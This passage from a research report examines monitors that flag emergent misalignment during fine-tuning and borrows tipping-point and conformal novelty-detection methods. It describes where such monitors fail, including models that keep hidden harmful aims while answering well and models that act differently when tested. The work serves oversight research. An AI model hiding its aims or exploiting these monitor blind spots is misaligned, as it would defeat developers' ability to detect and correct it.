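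| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Monitoring the training loss failed to identify almost half the dangerous checkpoints. This fits the earlier argument that a harmful change may have no recognisable effect on the loss.

The low false-alarm rate depends partly on the choice of regressor. On the calibration data, the random forest did slightly better by one measure and gradient boosting by another. A team could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting, and would then have had almost six times as many false alarms. Almost half the test checkpoints were dangerous, so these rates alone don't show how far to trust an alarm when danger is rare.

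The strongest competitor was a persona vector, a method Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor a model's character traits. The vector is the difference between the model's activations during "evil" answers and during helpful ones, and the method measures how far fine-tuning moves the model along it. Nghiem and colleagues recreated the vector from 1,000 pairs of answers for each model, keeping only coherent pairs that showed the trait. With ridge regression, it detected nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

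With the same linear regressor, the seven traits missed more than four times as many dangerous checkpoints as the persona vector. The traits did better only with regressors that can use combinations of drifts. One pair of Llama runs shows why combinations matter. Nghiem and colleagues found that most of the variation in drift lay along a single line, mainly towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The two runs had moved almost equally far along this line, but their drifts along the individual traits differed, and their misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%.

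The choice of traits also matters. When the researchers replaced them with seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions it missed 43.9%.

The monitor gave little early warning. Across the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the measured misalignment rate passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The median lead time was zero, as expected, because the regressor learns to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint and even a perfect one would have no lead time. The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less compute than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

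Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on how they measured misalignment. They retested the models on 140 different prompts with a different scoring scale. The monitor's alarms agreed with a large drop in this score at 96.4% of checkpoints. Replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed none of the danger labels at the end of the 36 runs.

### The same prompts with harmless answers

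If harmful datasets happened to cause more drift than harmless ones, a monitor could do well on these tests by responding to any large drift. To check for this, Nghiem and colleagues used a fourth unseen dataset, of stories that encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of each model on the reckless stories and another on the safe ones.

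The reckless stories raised the misalignment rate to between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model, while the safe stories left it below 0.5%. The safe stories still changed the models, causing 72% as much drift as the reckless stories in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. But the misalignment rates the monitor predicted for the safe-story runs were only 21% and 39% of those it predicted for the reckless-story runs.

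Across all checkpoints, with no further calibration, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones (6.2%) and raised false alarms at 2 of 216 safe ones (0.9%). This is good evidence that the monitor responds to more than the amount of drift. The runs are also a useful test of benign change, because the harmful and harmless ones differed only in the answers the models learned to give.

The monitor did worse on Qwen, the model with the mildest misalignment, than the overall miss rate suggests. It missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, and at the end of training it raised an alarm in only one of the three harmful runs. The six checkpoints it missed across the four models had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, close enough to the threshold for label noise to matter.

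### Calibrating without harmful advice

Two of the three test datasets consisted of harmful advice. The calibration set also included harmful medical advice, and one of the test datasets included medical questions. The test was therefore less demanding than the phrase "unseen datasets" suggests.

To make it harder, Nghiem and colleagues removed all three advice datasets from calibration and used only the advice runs as the test. They calibrated on insecure code, the mixture with harmful requests, number sequences, mathematics and the reckless sports stories. The random forest missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 5.3% of the safe ones. When they also removed the sports stories, misses rose to 68.0%. The results differed greatly between models:

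| Model | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, with sports stories | Misses | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, without sports stories | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |

The sports stories were the only remaining dataset that made every model dangerous. Mistral had also become dangerous when fine-tuned on insecure code and on the mixture, so there were still plenty of dangerous examples without the sports stories. The Mistral result shows that a monitor can recognise the effect of harmful advice without having seen any, provided it has seen enough examples of other kinds of danger.

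The monitor failed completely in Qwen and Gemma because of how a random forest works. Each prediction is an average of misalignment rates from the calibration data, so if none of those rates is above 6%, no prediction can be either, and the monitor can't raise an alarm whatever the signal. These failures are therefore not evidence that the seven traits had stopped responding to misalignment. But a lower threshold shared by all four models would probably not have solved the problem, because the AUROC also fell, from 0.978 to 0.674.

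Without advice or sports stories, the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no dangerous checkpoints, so every dangerous checkpoint in their original calibration set must have come from bad medical advice. For these two models, the test behind the original 1.8% miss rate was therefore whether a monitor calibrated on the effect of bad medical advice could recognise the effect of bad advice on other subjects.

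The monitor relied heavily on the medical advice in its original calibration set. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on only the other three datasets and tested it on the medical runs, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In Mistral, the monitor failed on a different dataset. When the mathematics runs were left out of calibration, it missed all nine checkpoints that had become dangerous during fine-tuning on harmless mathematics.

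Good results on known datasets can also lead to a bad choice of settings. The researchers looked for three traits that might replace all seven. They first chose harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness, the set whose worst result across the calibration data was best. On the unseen datasets, this set missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama. They also used another method on the same calibration data to choose honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility. That set missed only four, the same number as all seven traits together.

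### New models, training methods and starting points

An overseer would rarely have a monitor calibrated for the exact model and training method in use, so Nghiem and colleagues tried the monitor on two larger models without recalibrating it. It worked well on Microsoft's Phi-4, where the random forest missed no dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and gradient boosting missed 94.5%. Ridge regression, the weakest regressor in the main test, missed 34.5% and raised no false alarms.

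The random forest's predictions for Qwen 14B were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.832. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced its miss rate to 38.2% without adding false alarms, but the researchers needed the test labels to find this threshold. Calibrating a new random forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. An overseer could not have learned from the original calibration data that the monitor could be used unchanged on Phi-4 but not on Qwen 14B.

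The training method also affected how well the threshold worked. With full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, the drift reached its final size within about 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, which trains an adapter instead. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but it missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones because it consistently underestimated misalignment rates. Even rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the miss rate in the main test from 1.8% to 8.8%, with almost no effect on the AUROC.

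Longer runs created the opposite problem. Over 626 steps of training on a harmless instruction dataset, drift built up, and an alarm based only on distance along the main line of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues corrected this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the monitor the step count. The corrected monitor detected every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice and falsely flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless checkpoints in each of the four models. They could do this because they knew how the new runs would differ from the old ones.

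The monitor failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, raising no alarms at any threshold tested from 5% to 30%. This is probably because it measures drift from the starting model, and a checkpoint that stays as misaligned as its starting model has not drifted. After recalibration on such runs, the monitor flagged every checkpoint at a threshold of 5% or 10%. The best compromise was a threshold of about 22%, with "dangerous" also redefined as a rate above 22%. At that setting, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones. A developer would therefore need to know that a model was sound before starting to monitor it.

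### How unfamiliar the changes were

These experiments show that a detector can work on new datasets within one family of misalignment. The harmful runs varied much more in their training data than in their kind of misalignment. All of them used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the researchers used the same type of question to identify danger in each.

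The changes inside the models were also similar. The main direction of drift accounted for 78.6% of the variation between the calibration runs, and removing any one calibration dataset or adding the three test datasets hardly altered it. In related work, Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites further work in which different harmful fine-tuning tasks changed a shared set of directions in parameter space.

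This similarity probably explains much of the monitor's success. A monitor calibrated on emergent misalignment might also recognise other routes to misalignment if they produce the same internal change, but its low miss rate gives no reason to expect it to recognise routes that produce a different one. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern appears in other types of misalignment or in reinforcement learning, and they did not test deliberately hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

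The monitor would need a different design to work on pretraining, the first and longest part of a language model's training. Its trait directions come from a finished assistant that already responds to instructions about honesty or power. A randomly initialised network doesn't respond to such instructions, so it provides no meaningful trait directions and no aligned starting point from which to measure drift. Directions taken from a later checkpoint might not mean the same thing in an earlier one.

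The regressor may also miss hidden aims, because it uses openly misaligned answers to learn what counts as dangerous. If a model acquired a harmful aim but still gave good answers to all 72 questions, its checkpoints would enter the calibration set as safe, and the regressor would learn to treat any internal change that came with the aim as safe too.

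## What research on tipping points found about untrained kinds of transition

The fine-tuning tests don't show how detectors perform on new kinds of misalignment. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied a similar question for longer. They want warning of abrupt changes, or tipping points, such as the collapse of a fishery or an ocean current. They can't observe thousands of real collapses, so they train classifiers on simulated transitions of a few known types and apply them to systems whose transition type they may not know.

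### Slowing down before a bifurcation

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour that occurs when a condition, called the forcing, crosses a threshold. One example in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) is a model of a harvested population. The population fluctuates around a stable level until the harvesting rate passes about 0.26, when the stable level disappears and the population collapses.

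As a system approaches such a threshold, it usually takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down. Let $y_n$ be the distance between the $n$th reading and the stable level. Near that level, a simple equation describes the readings:

$$y_{n+1} = \phi\, y_n + e_n$$

Here $e_n$ is a random disturbance, and $\phi$ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next. It equals $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, where $\alpha$ is the recovery rate and $\Delta$ is the time between readings. At the bifurcation $\alpha$ falls to zero, so $\phi$ rises to 1.

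After three readings, an eighth of a disturbance remains when $\phi$ is 0.5, and about 86% remains when $\phi$ is 0.95. At the higher value, new disturbances add to what remains of earlier ones, and the variance of the readings, which is proportional to $1/(1-\phi^2)$, is almost eight times as large. The traditional method estimates $\phi$ or the variance in a moving window and treats an upward trend as a warning.

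In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review of early warnings for the climate, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list this method's assumptions. The forcing must move slowly and steadily towards a bifurcation at which a stable state loses stability. The noise must be simple and weak enough for the equation above to hold, and there must be enough good data to estimate the recovery rate.

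In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that even a bifurcation can occur without the usual signals in fairly simple ecological models. Recovery slows only along a particular combination of variables, so a measurement that barely depends on that combination gives no warning. Choosing the right measurement requires detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which scientists often gain only after the collapse.

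### Tipping through noise or speed

Ashwin and colleagues, in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), distinguished tipping at a bifurcation from two other kinds. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push a system out of its stable state, which breaks the assumption of weak noise. The system need not approach a bifurcation, so $\phi$ can stay constant until the system escapes.

Climate scientists have used the absence of an early-warning signal as evidence about what caused past transitions. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) reports that Ditlevsen and Johnsen classed the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age, as noise-induced partly because the variance had not risen beforehand.

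In rate-induced tipping, the forcing changes too quickly for the system to keep up. This breaks the assumption of slow forcing. One of the models that Sevinchan and colleagues use shows how it works. Without noise, its equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - 1.$$

If the forcing $\lambda$ stays fixed, $x$ settles at $-\lambda-1$ and recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Now let $\lambda$ rise at a constant speed $r$. The quantity $u = x + \lambda$ then follows

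$$\frac{du}{dt} = u^2 - 1 + r.$$

For $r$ below 1, $x$ trails behind the moving stable state at a constant distance. For $r$ above 1, the right-hand side is always positive, so $u$ grows without limit and the system tips, even though a stable state exists at every moment with the same recovery rate as before.

Some rate-induced tipping may still give a warning. If the speed $r$ itself rises slowly towards 1, $u$ passes through an ordinary bifurcation, and its recovery rate falls as $2\sqrt{1-r}$. According to *Tipping points in open systems*, the usual methods should work in cases like this. They are much less useful when the forcing accelerates suddenly.

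*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) raises the possibility that most tipping in nature is rate-induced, a kind the detectors were not trained on.

### Classifiers trained on simulated bifurcations

In 2021 Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated time series that approach three types of bifurcation. At a fold, a stable state disappears. At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to oscillation, and at a transcritical bifurcation two states exchange stability. They generated varied examples from random equations with polynomial terms, and used specialised software to find and label the bifurcations. The classifier worked on real transitions in the climate, in geology and in thermoacoustics, where heat and sound reinforce each other, according to *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023).

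The 2023 paper extended the approach to systems that change in separate steps, such as the intervals between heartbeats. It covered all five basic types of local bifurcation in such systems: fold, transcritical, pitchfork, period-doubling and Neimark–Sacker. The training series came from the simplest equation for each type, with extra terms and noise added.

The researchers tested two networks on simulated series held back from training. The first, which was given the end of each series, had an F1 score of 0.97 for detecting that a bifurcation was coming and 0.85 for identifying its type. The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The second network, which was given only the middle portions, scored 0.79 and 0.66. The researchers averaged the two networks' predictions in later tests.

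The researchers then simulated 5,000 time series from each of five models that the networks had not been trained on, drawn from cardiology, ecology and economics. In every model, the classifier was better than variance or autocorrelation at distinguishing series that were approaching a bifurcation from those that were not. It did worse when the forcing changed faster, a mild version of the condition that causes rate-induced tipping.

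The most realistic test used clusters of beating chick-heart cells treated with a drug. In 23 of 46 recordings, the intervals between beats began to alternate between long and short, which is a period-doubling bifurcation. The classifier identified the type correctly in 16 of the 23 and labelled the others as Neimark–Sacker bifurcations. It was only slightly better than the variance at detecting that a transition was coming.

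Autocorrelation usually falls before period-doubling, whereas it rises before a fold, so a one-sided alarm calibrated on folds would miss these transitions.

These tests used new systems but familiar types of bifurcation. The type also matters for forecasts of when a system will tip. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network to predict the forcing value at which a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation occurs. Its average error on six unseen models was about 9%. They explain that systems with the same type of bifurcation share a relationship between forcing and recovery rate, which the network can learn.

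Du Plessis and colleagues give the recovery rate as proportional to the remaining distance to the threshold before a Hopf bifurcation, but to the square root of that distance before a fold. Someone who extends the rate's current slope in a straight line, as would be correct for a Hopf bifurcation, will therefore expect a fold about twice as far away as it is.

### Results outside the training types

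Du Plessis and colleagues report that deep-learning classifiers are still prone to false positives, especially outside their training set. A classifier may put the probability of tipping at 1 well before the event, so high confidence does not show that a case resembles the training data. The researchers call for representative examples of series that do not tip, because a classifier can learn to ignore only the kinds of harmless variation it has been shown.

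Detectors can also miss transitions. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained a classifier on simulated "flickering", in which noise moves a system back and forth between two stable states. The classifier worked well on six models it had not seen in training. It also avoided the false alarms that variance gave when the noise grew stronger and then weaker without causing any switching. On real data, it detected flickering in a climate record and in the body temperatures of two dormice entering hibernation. It missed the flickering in two other dormouse records, and the researchers suspect this was because the spacing between the temperature spikes was unlike anything in the training set.

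Sevinchan and colleagues tested the effect of a new kind of tipping more directly. Their system, TipPFN, is a transformer trained on about 120,000 simulated systems with fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcations. It estimates how close a system is to tipping. Users can supply a few labelled runs of the same system alongside the new series, and TipPFN learns from them in context, without retraining.

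They compared TipPFN with older methods, including the 2021 classifier, on bifurcations and on rate-induced tipping. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over different lead times before the event. As before, guessing gives 0.5.

| System | Kind of tipping | 2021 classifier | TipPFN, no labelled runs | TipPFN, one labelled run | TipPFN, two labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | Bifurcation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
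| Four ecological and epidemic models (average) | Bifurcation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Atlantic circulation | Rate-induced | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Saddle-node model | Rate-induced | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Bautin model | Rate-induced | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Overheating soil | Rate-induced | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The Atlantic circulation is the clearest case, because the same simplified ocean model appears twice and only the kind of tipping differs. The 2021 classifier was excellent at detecting one kind but far worse than guessing on the other, rate-induced tipping. Its AUROC there was 0.10, which means that in about nine out of ten comparisons between a run that tipped and one that stayed safe, it gave the safe run the higher score. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.90, but nobody could have known to do so without labelled examples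 of rate-induced tipping.

The older classifiers may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. The 2021 classifier needs at least 500 readings, but the test windows had at most 128, so Sevinchan and colleagues stretched or padded them. Huang and colleagues had trained their classifier for rate-induced tipping on the saddle-node model, but it scored only 0.27 on that model in these tests, which suggests that the test conditions account for some of the failures. Those conditions can't explain TipPFN's score of 0.26 on the rate-induced ocean runs, because its designers built it for short windows.

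TipPFN's average on the four rate-induced systems rose from 0.49 to 0.79 with two labelled runs. Du Plessis and colleagues describe this as transfer to rate-induced and noise-induced tipping "with reasonable skill". That seems fair for the rate-induced kind, although Sevinchan and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best overall result on these same datasets. But the labelled runs came from the system being tested, so the new kind of tipping was no longer entirely unfamiliar. Someone overseeing a training run would need the equivalent, such as an earlier run of a similar model in which someone had already identified the onset of misalignment.

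Adding a few labelled runs can also make a detector perform worse. TipPFN did worse on overheating soil when given labelled runs. On brain recordings before epileptic seizures, its AUROC fell from 0.67 with no labelled runs to 0.36 with one, then rose to 0.82 with two.

The evidence on noise-induced tipping is limited. Only one dataset with that label has a reported AUROC, and it tracks water flea populations as their food supply shrinks. TipPFN's AUROC on it rose from 0.53 without labelled runs to 0.83 with two. However, Sevinchan and colleagues also describe the populations' extinctions as a transcritical bifurcation, a type included in the training data.

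### Histories chosen for how they ended

The way researchers choose examples for training and testing can make a warning signal appear where none exists. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described this error in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems that tip purely by chance, with no bifurcation approaching. According to the summary in *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016), the warning indicators produced more false positives in the systems that had tipped.

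The equation for critical slowing down shows why. Suppose $\phi$ is always 0.8 in a steady system, and we pick out moments when the reading is four standard deviations above normal, which is high enough to escape. The four readings before such a moment average 1.6, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 standard deviations above normal, in that order, whereas histories picked at random average zero throughout. This steady climb in the selected histories tends to increase both the variance and the estimated autocorrelation, although the system's stability hasn't changed.

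*The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* explains that the prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence if a suspect is guilty with the probability of guilt given the evidence. A researcher who studies only histories that ended in a transition can measure how often the signal preceded one. But the probability that a transition will follow the signal also depends on the histories that ended without a transition, which the researcher did not examine.

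In real financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that variability had risen before every known crash it examined. It also examined periods of rising prices, which a study of crashes alone would have left out, and found seven strong increases in variability with no crash afterwards.

The same error could easily affect the calibration of a transition detector. Researchers usually start from a run in which they know that induction heads formed, go back to the checkpoints just before, and look for a quantity that changed. Among thousands of quantities, some will have changed by chance. To learn how often the chosen quantity changes without a transition, researchers also need stretches of training that they selected without looking at what came next.

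*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a study of the Atlantic circulation, shows one way to build the comparison. The researchers kept only the data before the tipping point in each simulated collapse. They cut each run without a collapse at a false tipping point, drawn at random from the real tipping times. The classifier therefore could not separate the two groups by the length or timing of the series. This removes one artefact, but the runs that collapsed would still contain the chance build-up before a noise-induced escape.

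### Warning signals before harmless transitions

A real loss of stability can also be harmless, as Sonia Kéfi and colleagues reported in a 2013 paper, *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*. Critical slowing down depends on the stability of the current state and does not indicate where the system will go next.

The standard equation for a transcritical bifurcation, for example, is $dx/dt = \mu x - x^2$. While $\mu$ is negative, $x$ stays at zero and its recovery rate, $|\mu|$, falls to zero as $\mu$ rises to zero, so an observer would see the full warning signal. Once $\mu$ is positive, the stable state is at $x = \mu$, so at $\mu = 0.1$ the system has moved only from 0 to 0.1. At a fold the recovery rate also falls to zero, but the system then jumps because no stable state remains nearby.

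In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified whole classes of systems that always show warning signals without any critical transition. More data from such a system would only make the false alarm more convincing.

Classifiers that identify the type of bifurcation partly solve the problem, since some types usually lead to smooth changes and others to jumps. Bury and colleagues' classifier recognised folds well, but it often confused transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations, which have very similar equations. *Optimal sampling of spatial patterns improves deep learning-based early warning signals* (Deb, Mahendru and colleagues, 2024) still described predicting whether a transition will be sudden or smooth as an open problem. Even a correct prediction would not show whether the change was harmful, since induction heads form abruptly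 and are benign, while a misaligned aim could strengthen smoothly.

### How training differs from a tipping system

Simulated training data work in ecology because, as Zhuge and colleagues explain, a complicated system close to one of these bifurcations behaves like a system with only one or two variables and a known standard equation. A lake and an ocean current can therefore produce similar warning signals. Nobody has shown that a neural network with billions of parameters simplifies in this way before its internal mechanisms change.

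The slowing-down signal also requires a system that fluctuates around a stable state, but during training the parameters keep moving as the loss falls. Their fluctuations depend partly on the batch size and learning rate. Developers often change these on a schedule, so a rise in variance could come from the schedule alone.

Checkpoints are also scarce. With 20 readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 154 Pythia checkpoints make only seven non-overlapping windows of 20. A developer could record some quantities at every step, but estimating the LLC that often would take a lot of compute.

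Researchers can measure almost anything inside a model during training, which is an advantage over studying a lake. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues had only one series for each system, and Sevinchan and colleagues found that TipPFN improved when it received more variables. Developers can also repeat a small training run with different seeds, whereas the Atlantic circulation has only one history.

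Researchers who want to detect the onset of misaligned behaviour still lack a way to produce varied examples of it. Sevinchan and colleagues could generate 120,000 systems because they had equations for the bifurcations. No such equations exist for the onset of misaligned behaviour, so each new example requires another model organism and another training run.

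## Raising an alarm for anything unfamiliar

A novelty detector raises an alarm for any transition unlike the known benign ones, so it needs no examples of misaligned behaviour. Its designers still need enough known benign transitions to see how much these vary, and they must decide which differences to measure.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a transition is

A novelty detector for training could work like this:

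1. Describe every known benign transition by the same features. These might be its size (the change in the LLC), its duration in training steps, its location (the share of the change that occurs in early layers) and the data it affects (the share of the fall in loss that comes from computer code).
2. Divide each feature by its standard deviation among the known transitions, so that a feature measured in thousands of steps doesn't swamp one measured as a fraction.
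3. Measure the distance from each known transition to its nearest neighbour among the others.
4. When a new transition occurs, measure its distance from the nearest known one.
5. Raise an alarm if this distance is above a threshold chosen from the distances in step 3.

Suppose five known transitions each lie between 0.6 and 1.4 units from their nearest neighbour, and the alarm threshold is 1.5. A new transition 0.9 units from the formation of induction heads would raise no alarm, but one 3 units from the nearest known transition would. The detector works only on transitions that some signal has already revealed.

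The nearest-neighbour distance ignores correlations between features. If large transitions usually take a long time, a large and quick one should count as stranger than a large and slow one. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of a transition's features, $\mu$ is the average list, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features vary together. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes many transitions. With five transitions and four features, every known transition is the same distance from the average, about 1.8, whatever its features are (provided no feature is an exact combination of the others), so the distances can't be used to tell which known transitions are typical. With fewer than five, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance can't be computed.

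### How many known transitions an alarm needs

Conformal anomaly detection replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that has a guaranteed false-alarm rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) sets out the standard recipe, in which designers use some normal cases to build the score and hold back $n$ others for calibration. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the formula for comparing a new case with these. If a higher score means a stranger case, it is

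$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \ge d_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1},$$

where the numerator is one more than the number of calibration cases that score at least as high as the new one. The alarm sounds if $p$ is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate.

If the new transition is of the same kind as the known ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it ranks highest is $1/(n+1)$. This holds for any scoring method, even a useless one, so the guarantee limits the rate of false alarms but not of misses.

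The smallest possible p-value is also $1/(n+1)$. With five known stages it is 1/6, or about 17%, so a detector set to a 10% false-alarm rate never sounds, however strange the new transition is. A 1% rate requires at least 99 known transitions. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) advises physicists to choose the size of the calibration set based on the smallest p-value they need.

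Even with five stages, none are left over to build the score. Designers could compare each known stage with the other four, but they would compare a new stage with all five. This mismatch makes the ranks only approximately valid.

Bates and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, and each team has only one. For example, a detector that sounds for anything stranger than all five known transitions has an average false-alarm rate of 17%. But the chance that all five come from the most ordinary 70% of transitions is $0.7^5$, also about 17%, so about one team in six would have a real rate above 30%.

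A team that wants 95% confidence in its own detector needs more examples. If the real false-alarm rate were $r$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent cases would be $(1-r)^n$, and this must fall to 5% before the team can rule $r$ out. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, use this calculation to find the minimum for rates of 20%, 10% and 5%. The same formula gives the figure for 1%:

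| False-alarm rate | Known cases needed on average | Known cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The last column assumes the best possible result, with no false alarms in any of the cases, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Repeating a known transition doesn't add a new case. Thai and Nguyen studied detectors that look for defects in photographs of industrial products. They wanted a threshold that would work for a new category of product, but had only three or four categories left to certify it. They couldn't certify a usable threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried. When they counted individual photographs instead of categories, they had 72 to 191 units and could certify thresholds in 37–60% of cases, but those thresholds apply to a mixture of the products already in the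 archive.

Pooling the five stages from each of Hoogland and colleagues' five runs would give 25 examples and lower the smallest possible p-value to 4%. These examples show how much a known stage varies from run to run, but not how far a new kind of benign stage would lie from the known ones. Splitting the loss by token would produce thousands of small transitions, most of them from the same few runs.

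### Successive stages are not interchangeable

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the known and new transitions is equally likely. Without it, the new transition might not be equally likely to take each rank.

Stages of one training run don't fit this assumption well. The first four stages of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model lasted 1,000, 39,000, 86,000 and 194,000 steps. Each was longer than the last, so a detector that scored stages by duration would have ranked the second, third and fourth as the most extreme so far. Four exchangeable durations would come in increasing order only once in 24 cases. One run is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect a trend, because learning slows down as training continues. Some transitions also happen in a fixed order, as when previous-token heads form before induction heads.

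Designers can try to choose features without a trend. For example, they can divide each stage's last step by its first, which gives 40, 3.2 and 2.5 for the second, third and fourth regression stages. The later stages no longer look unusually long, but the ratio now falls from stage to stage.

A change in conditions can also break the guarantee. Thai and Nguyen calibrated a detector on four normal photographs of each product and set the false-alarm rate at 20%. After they added noise to the test photographs in one dataset, the actual rate was 34%. In a second dataset the detector raised fewer false alarms than intended, so the error can go in either direction. A new learning rate or data mixture could similarly affect a detector for training.

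Statisticians can partly correct for such shifts by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new one. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, show what this costs. With weights $w_i$ on the known cases and $w_{\text{new}}$ on the new one, the smallest possible p-value becomes

$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i}.$$

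Suppose each stage counts twice as much as the one before, so that five known stages have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the new one 32. The smallest possible p-value is then 32/63, or 51%, and the five stages contain about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones. In practice, designers must estimate the weights, typically by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, which is hardly possible with a single new transition.

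A standard way to remove the lower limit is to add a random draw to the p-value. With five equally weighted stages, a transition stranger than all of them would get a random p-value between 0 and 1/6. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise an alarm only 6% of the time, however dangerous it was. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read the p-value from its tail. This allows very small p-values without the random draw, but it replaces the exact guarantee with one that holds only as the calibration set grows. With five stages, a p-value of 1% would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

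### What a detector can learn from familiar cases alone

More data would solve some of these problems. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether unlimited data from familiar cases would be enough for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising cases from a different distribution than the training data.

In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar cases and produces a rule. It then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. A domain $D$ specifies how both kinds of case are distributed and how common each is, and $R_D(h)$ is the average error of a rule $h$ on that mixture. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if a single algorithm satisfies

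$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the set, with $\epsilon(n)$ falling to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, the algorithm must approach the best available rule in every domain, although its sample never contains an unfamiliar case.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the set contains all domains, unless the available rules are trivial, because benign and unfamiliar transitions can overlap. Suppose benign transitions have sizes spread evenly between 1 and 3. In one domain, unfamiliar transitions have sizes between 2 and 4, and in another, between 0 and 2. If unfamiliar transitions are more common than benign ones, the best rule raises an alarm above 2 in the first domain and below 2 in the second. The benign sample looks the same in both domains, so no algorithm can use it to choose the right rule, however large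 the sample is.

Detection can fail even when benign and dangerous transitions don't overlap. Imagine 1,000 equally common kinds of benign transition and one dangerous kind that differs from all of them. After 100 observations, at least 900 benign kinds remain unseen. A detector that accepts unseen kinds will miss the dangerous one, while one that rejects them will raise a false alarm for at least 90% of benign transitions. The designers could eventually observe all 1,000 benign kinds, but if the number of benign kinds is unlimited, no fixed amount of data is enough.

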